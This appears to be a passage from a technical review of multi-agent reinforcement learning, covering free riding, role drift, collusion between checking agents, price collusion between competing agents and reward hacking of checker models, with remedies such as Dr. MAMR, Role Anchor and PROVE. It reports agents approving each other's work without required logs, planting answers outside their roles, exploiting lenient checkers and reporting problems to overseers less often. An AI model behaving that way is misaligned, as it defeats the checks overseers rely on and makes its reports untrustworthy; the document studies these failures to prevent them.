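Dr. MAMR makes three changes to ReMA's training. It removes the division by the number of turns, so every turn has the same weight. It also adds two terms to the advantage, one for influence and one for restarting well:

A = A(result) + 0.1 × influence + 0.1 × restart

All three terms are first rescaled to have a similar spread.

Removing the division also has a risk, because a six-turn run then has three times the total weight of a two-turn run. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studied a single agent trained with a loss that also gives longer runs more weight. The agent tended to retry after a failed tool call, which made unsuccessful runs longer. In 73.6% of training batches, the extra weight turned the overall credit for tool calls from positive to negative, and the share of calls that ran successfully fell during training. Training could discourage an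 active reasoner in the same way if its long runs often fail.

Dr. MAMR calculates the influence term by comparing the probability of the next step when the current step is visible and when it is hidden. If hiding the current step lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.05, the influence is ln(0.20 / 0.05) = 1.39. Dr. MAMR then averages this value over steps with a similar meaning, including steps from other runs, so that the result depends less on particular wording. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the Shapley value, although the average is over similar steps rather than groups of agents.

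The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, so it would give this step −1.39. Adding that to the advantage would discourage influential steps. The sign is probably a misprint, since both agents' influence rose during Dr. MAMR's training.

Longer conversations can leave the reasoner stuck on its own earlier mistakes, and the restart term addresses this. The reasoner can write a marker signalling that it is discarding its previous work and starting again. Dr. MAMR judges whether this helped by hiding the discarded work and measuring how the probability of the team's final answer changes.

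| Final answer | Its probability when the old work is hidden | Restart reward |
|---|---|---|
| right | rises | +1 |
| right | falls | −1 |
| wrong | falls | +1 |
| wrong | rises | −1 |

An earlier test suggested that restarting can help even when the reasoner hasn't been trained to do it. When Zhang and colleagues told ReMA's reasoner that it could discard earlier work, scores rose by about 8% on AMC23 and OlympiadBench. Their example of a trained restart is less convincing, because the reasoner had already found the four points where two parabolas meet a circle and listed the same four after restarting.

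### How much the remedy helps

Dr. MAMR had higher average scores than ReMA on seven mathematics benchmarks at all three model sizes.

| Model | One agent, trained with GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

Dr. MAMR's training was also more stable than ReMA's. With the 7B model, ReMA's reward fell to zero after 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR continued to improve. ReMA's 3B team collapsed after 20 steps, and Dr. MAMR again continued to improve.

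Reducing free riding probably explains only part of Dr. MAMR's lead over ReMA. Before reinforcement learning, Dr. MAMR's model also learned from examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart. Four of ReMA's seven scores with the 7B model are identical to those from Wan and colleagues' single-turn experiment, which used 7,500 training problems from a different collection. If Zhang and colleagues took these scores from that experiment, the two methods also differ in their training data and number of turns.

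Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of Dr. MAMR with one part missing. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Division by turns kept | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 45.0 |
| No influence term | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
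| No restart behaviour | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 | 47.2 |

Every part seems to help, and the influence term helps most. The differences on AIME are only one or two problems, so the consistent order across benchmarks is more informative than any single score. However, these scores measure accuracy, which a part could improve without making the reasoner more active. Counting blank and copied outputs in each version would show which change reduces free riding. Removing only the division from ReMA would test the proposed cause most directly.

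### Scoring every turn made training collapse

ReMA collapsed after about 30 training steps when Zhang and colleagues tried a process reward, which might seem a simpler remedy because a blank should score poorly. The reward came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model trained to judge steps in mathematical solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to reward hacking.

Their formula suggests another possible cause. It adds the process score to the probability ratio ρ in GRPO's objective, although one would expect it to add the score to the reward or the advantage. If a turn has a ratio of 1 and a process score of 0.8, the sum is 1.8, which is above the usual clipping limit of 1.2. Clipping then removes the gradient if the run succeeded, so the model learns nothing from that turn, but if the run failed, the gradient remains and makes the turn less probable.

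If the software followed this formula, the model learned mostly from failures, and well-scored turns in successful runs had no effect. That could ruin training even if no agent exploited the scores, so the collapse is weak evidence against process rewards in general.

### Could agents exploit a reward for influence?

Agents can exploit a reward for influence because it measures whether a step changes the next one, not whether the step improves the answer. An instruction to write the next reply in French would have a large influence but contribute nothing to the mathematics.

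A more likely exploit involves copying. If the reasoner in the ELLIPSE example had replied to the planner's calculation by repeating 2,520 instead of returning a blank, the planner would have received a high influence score for its mistake, because hiding the calculation would have made that reply much less likely. The influence term therefore rewards the planner for supplying an answer to copy, although it gives the reasoner little for copying it.

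The weight of 0.1 limits this incentive when the runs on a problem have different results. If they all succeed or all fail, the advantage for the result is zero, and the update depends only on influence and restarts.

Zhang and colleagues report no such exploitation, and accuracy rose along with both agents' influence. But training rewarded influence, so its rise is not independent evidence that the reasoner became more useful. A better test would be to replace the trained reasoner's intermediate replies with blanks. If the team solved just as many problems, the replies had changed the conversation without helping.

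A safer reward would depend on how an action changes the final result. Malenfant's method CREDIT uses this kind of reward to optimise the agents' prompts. It uses pairs of tasks that look identical but hide different dangers, so guessing from a visible pattern cannot work for both. It replays each task with and without the lookup and credits the lookup with the improvement, minus a penalty for using it. In tests with five models, the agents still looked up dangers when Malenfant removed or reversed the pattern that the earlier prompts had relied on. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed the whole process almost perfectly, but the smaller open models had trouble using the warnings they received.

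## Agents that abandon their roles while the answers stay right

An agent can also leave its role by doing too much. Suppose the calendar team's planner, which is prompted not to write code, puts the finished function in its plan. The coder copies it, the tests pass, and the team earns its full reward. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) call this role drift, meaning that an agent stops doing its assigned part during training while the team's final score holds or rises.

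Role drift differs from free riding, in which an agent does too little and the team does worse. The drifting planner does more work than before, and the team's score may go up. Role drift also differs from an ordinary mistake. If the planner leaves out the sorting step, it has done its own job badly and the tests fail. But when the planner writes the code itself, the tests don't detect that it has left its role.

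### Why checking the answer does not help

A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to two runs that end with the same function, even if different agents wrote it.

Training can even favour a planner that drifts into the coder's role. Suppose the coder succeeds 60% of the time with an ordinary plan and 90% of the time with a plan that contains the code. If the planner writes both kinds equally often, the average reward is 0.75, so plans with code have an expected advantage of +0.15 and ordinary plans −0.15. More precise credit assignment does not correct this, because the code did help the team. A method such as C3, which measures how each message changes the result, would favour the same plans with less noise, so the drift might set in sooner.

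Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) anticipated this failure in *RLAD*, where they trained one model to write hints for another. The hint writer's reward is the solver's success rate, so it can earn a high reward by solving the problem itself and passing on the answer. Qu and colleagues told the hint writer not to reveal solutions and used a language model to check the hints for answers. They also tested the hints in its initial training examples by giving them to a model without the problem, to see whether it could answer correctly from the hint alone.

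### A decomposer that plants answers

Cao and colleagues trained two teams and measured the drift in each. The first team answers MuSiQue questions that require several facts. A decomposer, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the question and some supporting passages and writes two to four simpler sub-questions. A much smaller solver, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answers them in order and gives the final answer. If a sub-question depends on an earlier answer, the decomposer should refer to that answer as "#1" or "#2" instead of copying the name from the passages. The reward depends only on the final answer.

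One question asks which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer's sub-questions, slightly shortened, were:

1. Where is Imperial, Texas?
2. Which counties are near Pecos County?
3. Which other county borders Pecos County?

Pecos County is the answer to the first sub-question. The decomposer had found it in the passages and written it into the other two sub-questions, where it should have put "#1".

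This kind of drift is measured by the share of sub-questions that contain a name from the answer key. In this example the names are Pecos County and Crockett County, and two of the three sub-questions contain one. Across the test questions, the share rose from 0.14 before training to 0.60 after ten epochs, or passes through the training questions. Most of the rise came just after the fourth epoch, when the share tripled within a single epoch, which suggests that training reinforced the shortcut quickly once the decomposer had found it. The share rose two- to fivefold with each of the three random seeds.

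In this example, the decomposer gives away only the answer to the first step, Pecos County, and the solver still has to find Crockett County. Giving away the final answer would be more serious, but the probe appears to count intermediate and final answers alike, so a rate of 0.60 does not mean that the decomposer answered 60% of the questions by itself.

### A reader that relies on memory

The second team answers yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, another set of questions that require combining several facts. One agent writes a search query, a fixed search program retrieves a Wikipedia passage, and a second agent, the reader, answers from it. Both agents are Qwen2.5-3B models. The reader's prompt tells it to use the passages and to say so if they do not support an answer.

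To test whether the reader does this, Cao and colleagues changed the passages. One question is whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The original passages place both in California, so the answer is yes. The altered passages place Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that still answers yes instead of no is relying on memory.

Before reinforcement learning, the reader followed the altered passages in 86% of cases. Afterwards, it followed them in 54% according to the paper's text, or 58.9% according to its results table. A reader that ignored the passages would score 50.6%.

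The reward favours answering from memory because the search program sometimes returns the wrong passage. A reader that follows its role then says it cannot answer and gets no reward, whereas a guess from memory may be right. Such refusals probably also explain why the team's accuracy stayed below 50% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would do about as well.

The reader had gone through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Without that fine-tuning, the same model followed the altered passages 65.9% of the time, so reinforcement learning mostly undid what the fine-tuning had taught. The drifted reader still needed the passages for many of its correct answers. It answered 18.7% of questions correctly when given an unrelated passage, compared with 44.7% in normal use.

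### How Role Anchor works

Role Anchor, the remedy that Cao and colleagues propose, adds a penalty when training changes the effect of the role prompt. It compares the role prompt with a neutral prompt that leaves out the instruction it is meant to protect. The reader's neutral prompt contains only a request for a concise answer. The decomposer's keeps the request for sub-questions with "#1" references but omits the rule against copying names. Before training, the decomposer planted names in 13% of its sub-questions with the role prompt and 21% with the neutral one, so the rule already had a measurable effect.

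At each position in an agent's output, the method does the following:

1. Take the five next tokens that the current model finds most probable.
2. For each token v, compare its probability under the two prompts, where h is the text so far: u(v) = log π(v | h, role) − log π(v | h, neutral).
3. Subtract the average of u over the five tokens. The result, ū(v), shows which tokens the role prompt favours relative to the others.
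4. Calculate the same quantity, ū₀(v), with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.
5. Square the difference between the two and average it over tokens and positions:

L = mean[ (ū(v) − ū₀(v))² ]

Training then maximises the expected reward minus λL, summed over the agents with assigned roles. The weight λ sets the strength of the anchor.

Suppose the decomposer has written "What is the population of" and can continue only with "#1" or "Nepal". The table gives the probability of "#1", and the remaining probability goes to "Nepal".

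| | With role prompt | With neutral prompt | ū("#1") | Penalty L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.69 | 0 |
| After training, role prompt has lost its effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.48 |
| After training, both probabilities have fallen | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.69 | 0 |

Before training, u is ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47 for "#1" and ln(0.2 / 0.5) = −0.92 for "Nepal". Their average is −0.22, and subtracting it leaves +0.69 and −0.69. When the role prompt loses its effect, both values become zero, so each squared difference is 0.48.

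In the last row, the penalty is zero even though the decomposer inserts "Nepal" half the time instead of one time in five. This is because the role prompt still multiplies the odds of "#1" by four, as it did before training, and Role Anchor preserves the effect of the prompt rather than the behaviour itself. Cao and colleagues intend this, so that the agent is free to improve at its task. The behaviour did stay in role in their experiments, but a penalty of zero doesn't prove that an agent has kept its role.

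The method adds roughly 20% to training time. It also needs access to the model's weights and probabilities, so developers cannot apply it to an agent they can reach only through a company's API.

### The cost in accuracy

The table shows averages over three seeds at the end of training.

| Team | Measure | Reinforcement learning alone | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposer and solver | Accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
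| | Sub-questions with a planted name | 0.596 | 0.143 |
| Search and reader | Accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| | Follows altered passages | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| | Right answer despite an unrelated passage | 0.187 | 0.030 |

The reader's loss of 0.067 is about 12 of the 176 test questions. The decomposer's team lost 0.253, or about 51 of 200.

A weaker anchor might not reduce the reader's accuracy. When Cao and colleagues compared several anchor strengths, λ = 0.02 raised accuracy from 0.34 to 0.41 and the share of altered passages that the reader followed from 0.75 to 0.90. They suggest that mild enforcement can help when memory is less reliable than the passages. However, the reader without an anchor scored 0.34 in this comparison but 0.447 in the main experiment, and even the best anchored setting falls short of that higher score.

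### Did 86% of the decomposer's gain come from drift?

Reinforcement learning alone raised the decomposer team's accuracy from 0.240 to 0.550, a gain of 0.310. With Role Anchor, the gain was 0.057. Cao and colleagues report that Role Anchor removed 86% of the gain, averaged over three seeds with a spread of ±19 percentage points. Calculated from the average accuracies, the loss is 1 − 0.057 / 0.310, or 82%. The researchers conclude that most of the improvement from reinforcement learning alone came from the decomposer doing the solver's job.

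This number equals the share due to drift only if the anchor blocks nothing but drift. A decomposer could also learn legitimate skills, such as ordering its sub-questions better or wording them so that a small solver understands them. The penalty applies at every position in the output, not only where a name could appear, so it may also suppress some of this learning.

The comparison of anchor strengths gives some reason to suspect this. The decomposer's main result uses λ = 1, 20 times the reader's setting. As λ increased, the rate of planted names fell almost steadily, but accuracy was lower at middle values of λ than at λ = 1. If planted names alone explained the lost accuracy, accuracy should have kept falling as well. In this comparison, accuracy at λ = 1 was 0.35, which would put the loss at about 65%.

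Cao and colleagues also examined the changes to the decomposer's weights. Without the anchor, successive changes pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.36, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. With the anchor, the similarity was 0.07, and the changes had almost no component along what the paper calls the drift direction. But this direction is the average change in the unanchored decomposer while its drift was strongest, so it includes whatever else the decomposer was learning then, and an anchor that blocked most learning would produce the same result.

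Cao and colleagues chose a weak solver, with 0.5 billion parameters, partly to increase the pressure to drift. Abstract sub-questions are often too hard for a model that small, so better decomposition can raise the score only a little. A stronger solver would leave more room for legitimate gains.

A more direct test would keep the unanchored decomposer, replace each planted name in its sub-questions with the proper reference, and have the solver answer again. Any accuracy above 0.240 would then come from better decomposition.

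Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, found a similar shortcut with models closer in size. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B tutor to help a simulated student, Llama 3.1-8B, with mathematics problems. The reward was the student's success after the conversation, minus a penalty if judge models found that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly.

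| Tutor | Improvement in the student's success, in points | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

A penalty of 0.5 brought the leaks below their original level and removed 5.3 of the 24.9 points that training had added, or 21%. The stricter penalty removed 60%. So the shortcut appears in other teams too, but the 86% figure comes from one team under one penalty, and the share of the gain that depends on the shortcut varies with the partner, the task and how strictly developers suppress it.

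### Measuring fidelity to a role

Cao and colleagues had to know how each agent might drift before they could design the probes for planted names and altered passages. Other measures assume less about the drift, but each has gaps.

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overstepping rate | a judge decides whether each response goes beyond the agent's role | violations that look like normal work |
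| Functional collapse | counts runs in which every agent states its own final answer in the first round | an agent that solves the task without stating the answer |
| Evidence masking | compares the probability of the agent's next step with and without the retrieved text | whether the text was relevant |
| Role-drift energy | adds scores for leaving one's role, entering another's, using forbidden kinds of statement and breaking written rules | any duty missing from the written role |

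Swapping two agents' trained policies, as Zhao and colleagues did, can show that the agents have different skills, but it can't show that either one does its assigned job.

*Mind Your Own Role* (2026) found that agents overstepped mainly in a few roles in the two frameworks it studied, so developers may not need to watch every agent equally. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (2026) reduced overstepping in a ChatDev software team by adding a term for role clarity when fine-tuning the agents.

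Measures can also serve as rewards. In *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used evidence masking to train a single search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. When rewarded only for its final answer, the agent used supporting evidence in 21.9% of cases, and its answers had an F1 score of 0.372. Also rewarding the use of evidence raised both figures, to 60.7% and 0.504. A run with standard GRPO scored 0.429, however, so the gain in F1 may be closer to 7.5 points than 13. When Guo and colleagues rewarded only the use of evidence, the agent also relied more on irrelevant text (28.9% compared with 11.3%).

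Developers can instead enforce a role through the format of messages. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained team's planner an output format with no field for an answer. This stopped the planner from stating an answer, though not from calculating one. Between 8% and 17% of runs ran out of attempts to produce a valid message and never finished, and overall accuracy did not improve. A format like this would not have stopped the decomposer in Cao and colleagues' experiment, because it planted names inside otherwise valid sub-questions.

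### Does drift matter if the answers are right?

Roles can serve purposes that the final score does not measure, such as auditing. When a sub-question mentions Pecos County, a name that the solver has not found, a person reading the record cannot tell where it came from. If the name is wrong, no recorded step shows the mistake.

Another is adapting to changed data. Systems look up passages because the facts may have changed since the model was trained. The anchored reader is 6.7 points less accurate on ordinary questions but 28 points more accurate when the passages contradict what the model remembers. At those rates, it would be more accurate overall once about 19% of questions concerned changed facts. In practice the threshold is probably higher, because the probe seems to give the reader the relevant passages, which a real search may fail to find.

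Fixed roles also let developers improve the team by installing a better solver. This would help little if the decomposer writes the answers into the sub-questions, because the solver then has little to do but copy them. Cao and colleagues did not test a different solver. They also argue that drift prevents several solvers from working in parallel, but their example suggests otherwise. The second sub-question has to wait for the first answer when it contains "#1", but it can be answered immediately when the decomposer has already filled in Pecos County.

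Keeping agents in role can improve results too. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, use "role drift" for any single message that exceeds an agent's authority, whether or not the agent has been trained. Their controller checks each message against the agent's written role and has it rewritten if necessary. In a team of twelve agents on EntCollabBench, a test of office work with permissions and approvals, task success was 76.4% with the controller and 66.8% with the best alternative. Success on these tasks depends partly on staying within one's authority, so this gain may not carry over to mathematics or question answering. A version of the controller that forbade any overlap between roles reached only 69.8%, because different roles legitimately share skills such as reasoning and using evidence.

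However, the designer may have divided the work badly. In Cao and colleagues' first team, a 7-billion-parameter decomposer has the question and the passages but must leave the answer to a solver one fourteenth its size. The drift here looks like training correcting a poor design. The paper doesn't report how well the decomposer answers alone, which would show whether the team needed a solver.

Yang and colleagues found that the conventional roles of planner, executor and reviewer can be unnecessary or even harmful. Replacing all three role prompts with one generic prompt did not lower the accuracy of first answers. After a wrong first answer, the team without roles recovered more often, because the reviewer in the team with roles often withheld its answer and so received less feedback. When they kept the roles but forced a submission in every round, recovery on 400 mathematics problems rose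 from 19.8% to 61.3%. The harm therefore seems to have come from the reviewer's power to withhold answers rather than from specialisation. Submitting often was unusually valuable in this experiment, because the evaluator had the correct answers and gave hints.

Training can also change how agents divide their work if nobody fixes the division. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one shared policy to play a chief executive and up to eight specialists, with the same reward for all. The chief executive writes the specialists' roles for each task. In software tasks, the share of opening plans that split the work by component fell from 71% to 36% during training, while the share that separated building, testing and reviewing rose from 22% to 49%. A designer who had fixed the original split would have counted the new plans as drift. The average score on 16 benchmarks rose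 from 46.3% to 51.8%, but many other behaviours changed in the same period, so the new division may not have caused the improvement.

The agents continued to refuse harmful actions, but in two of three safety scenarios they reported problems to human overseers less often as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, though their experiments do not isolate the cause.

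The case for letting agents choose their own roles is also weaker for less capable models. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), untrained Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 3.5% higher with roles they chose themselves than with fixed ones, while GLM-5 agents scored 9.6% lower. The paper's larger headline gain of 14% compares self-chosen roles with roles assigned by a coordinator, but only the agents choosing their own roles could read their predecessors' finished work. All the tasks were artificial, and language models scored the results.

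For some roles, a better score cannot make up for drift. A student who copies the tutor's solution has not learned to solve the problem. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) therefore rewards the tutor only if it withholds the solution, instead of applying a penalty that the student's success could outweigh. In the calendar team, by contrast, the developers could let the planner write the function if it writes better code than the coder and nobody needs the plan for auditing or for use with another coder.

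## Reward hacking that involves more than one agent

Role drift can be a form of reward hacking by a single agent, like making redundant tool calls or starting helpers with nothing to do. Other kinds involve at least two agents. Suppose the calendar team's tester is meant to run the tests before it approves the coder's function.

| Failure | Example in the calendar team | What the evidence concerns |
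|---|---|---|
| Collusion: agents meant to check one another gain reward by approving work without the required check | the tester approves the function without running the tests, and both agents receive the reward | behaviour that develops within a run while the weights stay fixed; one study then changed the weights to remove it |
| Joint drift: a checker learns alongside the worker, and its scores lose their meaning | over many updates, the tester comes to approve almost everything | changed weights |
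| Copied cheating: one agent finds a way to pass without doing the task, and others copy it | one coder satisfies a faulty test without merging any bookings, and other coders reuse its code | behaviour within a run; in one study, the first agent had learned to cheat in training, but the agents that copied it had not |

If a behaviour depends on what the agents have read in a run, developers can end it by restarting without that history, but a change in the weights carries over to every later run.

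### Two agents that check each other

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, trained agents against collusion in a game designed by Shi and colleagues. Two agents work together for ten episodes. Each episode has four steps:

1. Each agent solves its own task with tools, such as analysing code or searching data. A log records its tool calls.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages, with at most 200 characters per message.
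3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's answer. The rule allows it to accept only if it has received the other's complete log.
4. The game tells both agents whether their verdicts were right, and each agent earns ten points for every right verdict by either of them. Each then writes a private note, which it can read in later episodes.

The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but five messages hold only about 1,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, and an agent that follows the rule has to reject every answer. Since about 87% of the answers are right, the game marks this agent's verdict wrong in about 87% of episodes.

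In one run, an agent concluded from this feedback that it "shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing." It then accepted an answer that came without the log, and the game marked the verdict as correct. Its partner had reached the same conclusion, so from then on they approved each other's work without checking it.

With Qwen3.6-27B, no agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but every agent had done so by the sixth. Shi and colleagues found that collusion began in 93.6% of runs across ten models. Accurate feedback led each agent separately to the same behaviour, so collusion required no secret agreement or intention to deceive. The agents' weights stayed fixed throughout, and the change came from what they remembered.

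Removing the incentive afterwards may not stop agents from colluding. Cahyono (2026), cited by Luo and colleagues, found that colluding agents kept accepting unverified work without the incentive and with a new partner.

### Why a penalty for wrong approvals is hard to set

Let p be the probability that the other agent's answer is right. Without the log, accepting earns an expected 10p points for this verdict, and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). At p = 0.87, that is 8.7 points for accepting and 1.3 for rejecting. Accepting has the higher expected score whenever p is above 1/2.

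An obvious remedy is an extra penalty λ for accepting a wrong answer. Suppose a right verdict earns +1, a wrong rejection −1 and a wrong acceptance −(1 + λ). The expected rewards are then

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting pays more if p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) > (1 − p) − p. Moving the terms without λ to the left side gives 2p > (1 − p)(2 + λ), and solving for λ gives

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

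To make rejection the better choice, the penalty therefore has to exceed (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

| Probability p that the answer is right | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.87 | 11.4 |
| 0.95 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 196 |

The better the agents are at their tasks, the larger the penalty must be, so a penalty that works at the start of training may become too small as they improve. The value of p also varies between tasks. If the penalty is very large, a few wrong acceptances can dominate the update.

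An agent that accepts everything gives the right verdict 87% of the time in this game, but it never catches a mistake. A reward for right verdicts therefore doesn't measure whether the agent checks anything.

### Rewarding verdicts for their evidence

PROVE bases the reward on whether the evidence arrived.

| Complete log received? | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | right | +1 |
| yes | wrong | −1 |
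| no | reject | 0 |
| no | accept | −1 |

Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, whatever the value of p, so developers have no penalty to tune. A correct verdict based on the log earns +1. An agent that judges correctly with probability q after reading the log has an expected reward of 2q − 1, so obtaining the log is better than rejecting everything if q is greater than 1/2.

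During training, the agents still see the original points and feedback. Only the reward used for the updates changes, so the agents have to learn to follow the rule while still getting feedback that they were wrong.

PROVE gives each output a reward for the result that it influences most directly:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| verdict | its own reward from the table above |
| message | the average of both agents' verdict rewards |
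| private note | the reward of the same agent's next verdict |
| work on the agent's own task | +1 if the answer is right, −1 if it is wrong |

It then computes each output's advantage by comparing it with the outputs at the same point in three other runs of the same tasks. The next example follows one agent through three episodes in which the log never arrives, and shows why a single score for the whole run would not work.

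| Run | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Total reward | Advantage from the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | reject | accept | −1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | reject | accept | accept | −2 | −1.73 |
| 3 | reject | reject | accept | −1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | reject | reject | accept | −1 | +0.58 |

If every output received the advantage of its whole run, training would reinforce the forbidden acceptances in episode 3 of runs 1, 3 and 4. PROVE instead compares the runs one episode at a time. In episode 2, the acceptance gets an advantage of −1.73 and the three rejections get +0.58 each. In episode 3, all four verdicts are the same, so each gets zero.

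Training can therefore correct collusion only while some runs still contain rejections. Luo and colleagues' six-episode training runs suit this requirement because the untrained model first colluded between the second and sixth episodes. In later episodes it colluded almost every time, which would have left few rejections to reinforce.

### What PROVE changed

Luo and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter for Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs, with the model playing both agents. Some runs allowed longer messages so that the agents could send the complete log. The table gives the results for ten new task sequences of ten episodes each.

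| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Single verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Agents' own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The first two rows are for runs in which the log could not be sent, and the last row covers both kinds of run. The 95% interval for the change in task success extends from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0, so training may have caused a modest drop that the experiment was too small to detect.

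Rewarding the agents' own work seems to have protected task success. After four updates, teams trained with this reward solved 86.7% of their tasks and colluded in 8.3% of episodes in a six-episode test. Teams trained without it solved 80.8% and colluded in 25.0%. The worker and checker share the same weights, so an update aimed only at the verdicts can also change how the agent solves tasks.

The trained behaviour persisted when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or changed the message limit, with collusion in at most 1.7% of episodes. It also persisted with an untrained partner. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the partner kept accepting without the log as often as before. All the agents had the same prompts and kept their memories, so the difference came from the trained agent's weights.

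The improvement was smaller in runs where the log could be sent. Acceptances without the complete log fell from 47.5% to 33.0% of verdicts. Some of the remaining cases were near misses, such as when the log was complete but in a slightly different format that the checking program did not recognise.

The trained agents also became only slightly better at catching mistakes in these runs, accepting a wrong answer in 15 of 200 verdicts, down from 18 before training. When the log could not be sent, the number of wrong answers accepted fell from 21 to 1, because the trained agents rejected nearly everything. Luo and colleagues report that agents rejected 70.4% of wrong answers after training, up from 25.0%, but most of this rise came from runs in which the rule required them to reject every answer. PROVE taught the agents to withhold approval when evidence was missing more than it taught them to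 judge the evidence.

### Where this remedy applies

PROVE needs a program that can check whether the evidence arrived. In this game, the program splits the log into 50-character pieces and requires at least 99% of them to appear exactly in the messages. A similar reward could train the calendar team's tester to approve a function only after running the tests, since a program can record the test run. It would be hard to reward the tester this way for reading the code carefully or choosing the right boundary cases. Checking those takes judgment, which is why Luo and colleagues exclude such rules.

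The agents also must not be able to tamper with the record. If the tester can write the test log, the reward might teach it to produce a convincing log. Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs or logs that agents can add to but not alter.

They tested one game and one trained model. They did not compare it with a team trained on the original reward for right verdicts, so the prediction that such training would build collusion into the weights rests on the calculation above. PROVE's collusion rate was lower than those of all ten models Shi and colleagues had tested, which ranged from 14.0% to 85.0%. But those models had not been trained in this game, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model would collude least elsewhere.

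### Collusion between competitors, and copies that think alike

Collusion can also arise between agents that are meant to compete. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments from August in which three to eight agents in a market paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

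The prices may match partly because copies of one model behave similarly. In another of these experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a game chose the same name for their version of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the others, all the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

Anthropic tested existing models, so these results concern behaviour within a run. They also suggest a weakness in teams built from one model. If the tester is a copy of the coder, it may overlook the same boundary case and approve a faulty function, even though it has checked the code and gains nothing from approving it.

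### When worker and checker change together

In joint drift, training makes the checker less useful. Suppose the coder is rewarded when the checker approves its functions, and the approval rate rises from 60% to 80% during training. The coder may have learned to write better functions, or the checker may have learned to approve more of the same ones. If both roles share weights, a single update can cause either change, and the measured reward rises in both cases.

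*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this risk for a model that writes answers and also scores them. Without a safeguard, the model can drift towards approving everything, which the paper calls always-yes collapse. In its experiment, 400 steps of training without a safeguard lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by about 19 points, to well below the original model's score.

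Once the checker approves everything, its scores no longer help the worker, because every advantage is zero.

Zhang uses the term "verifier collusion" for cases where a worker and a checker from the same model family drift together. In these cases the updates change the checker itself, whereas the agents in Shi and colleagues' game had fixed weights and learned from feedback in their memories.

Freezing the checker prevents this drift, but the worker can still learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two fixed checkers on medical and science questions. The weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgments, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. Training with the weaker checker sharply raised the scores that checker gave, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off.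 The stronger checker reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

A widening gap between the checker's scores and an outside panel's can therefore have two causes. Developers could distinguish them by saving some answers from the start of training and having the current checker rescore them. If the scores have risen, the checker has become more lenient; otherwise, the worker has probably learned to exploit mistakes the checker was already making.

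Another safeguard is to reward the checker for judging correctly. *V1* (2026) trains one model to write programs and to judge pairs of them, using prepared test cases to determine which programs are correct. The checker no longer gains by approving everything, but because it shares weights with the writer, the model can make judging easier by writing two empty programs and correctly marking both as failures. The checking reward then rises while the programs get worse. Leaving out pairs in which both programs are wrong removes this incentive. *V1* reports that, with its safeguards in place, training on both tasks produced better programs than ordinary reinforcement learning.

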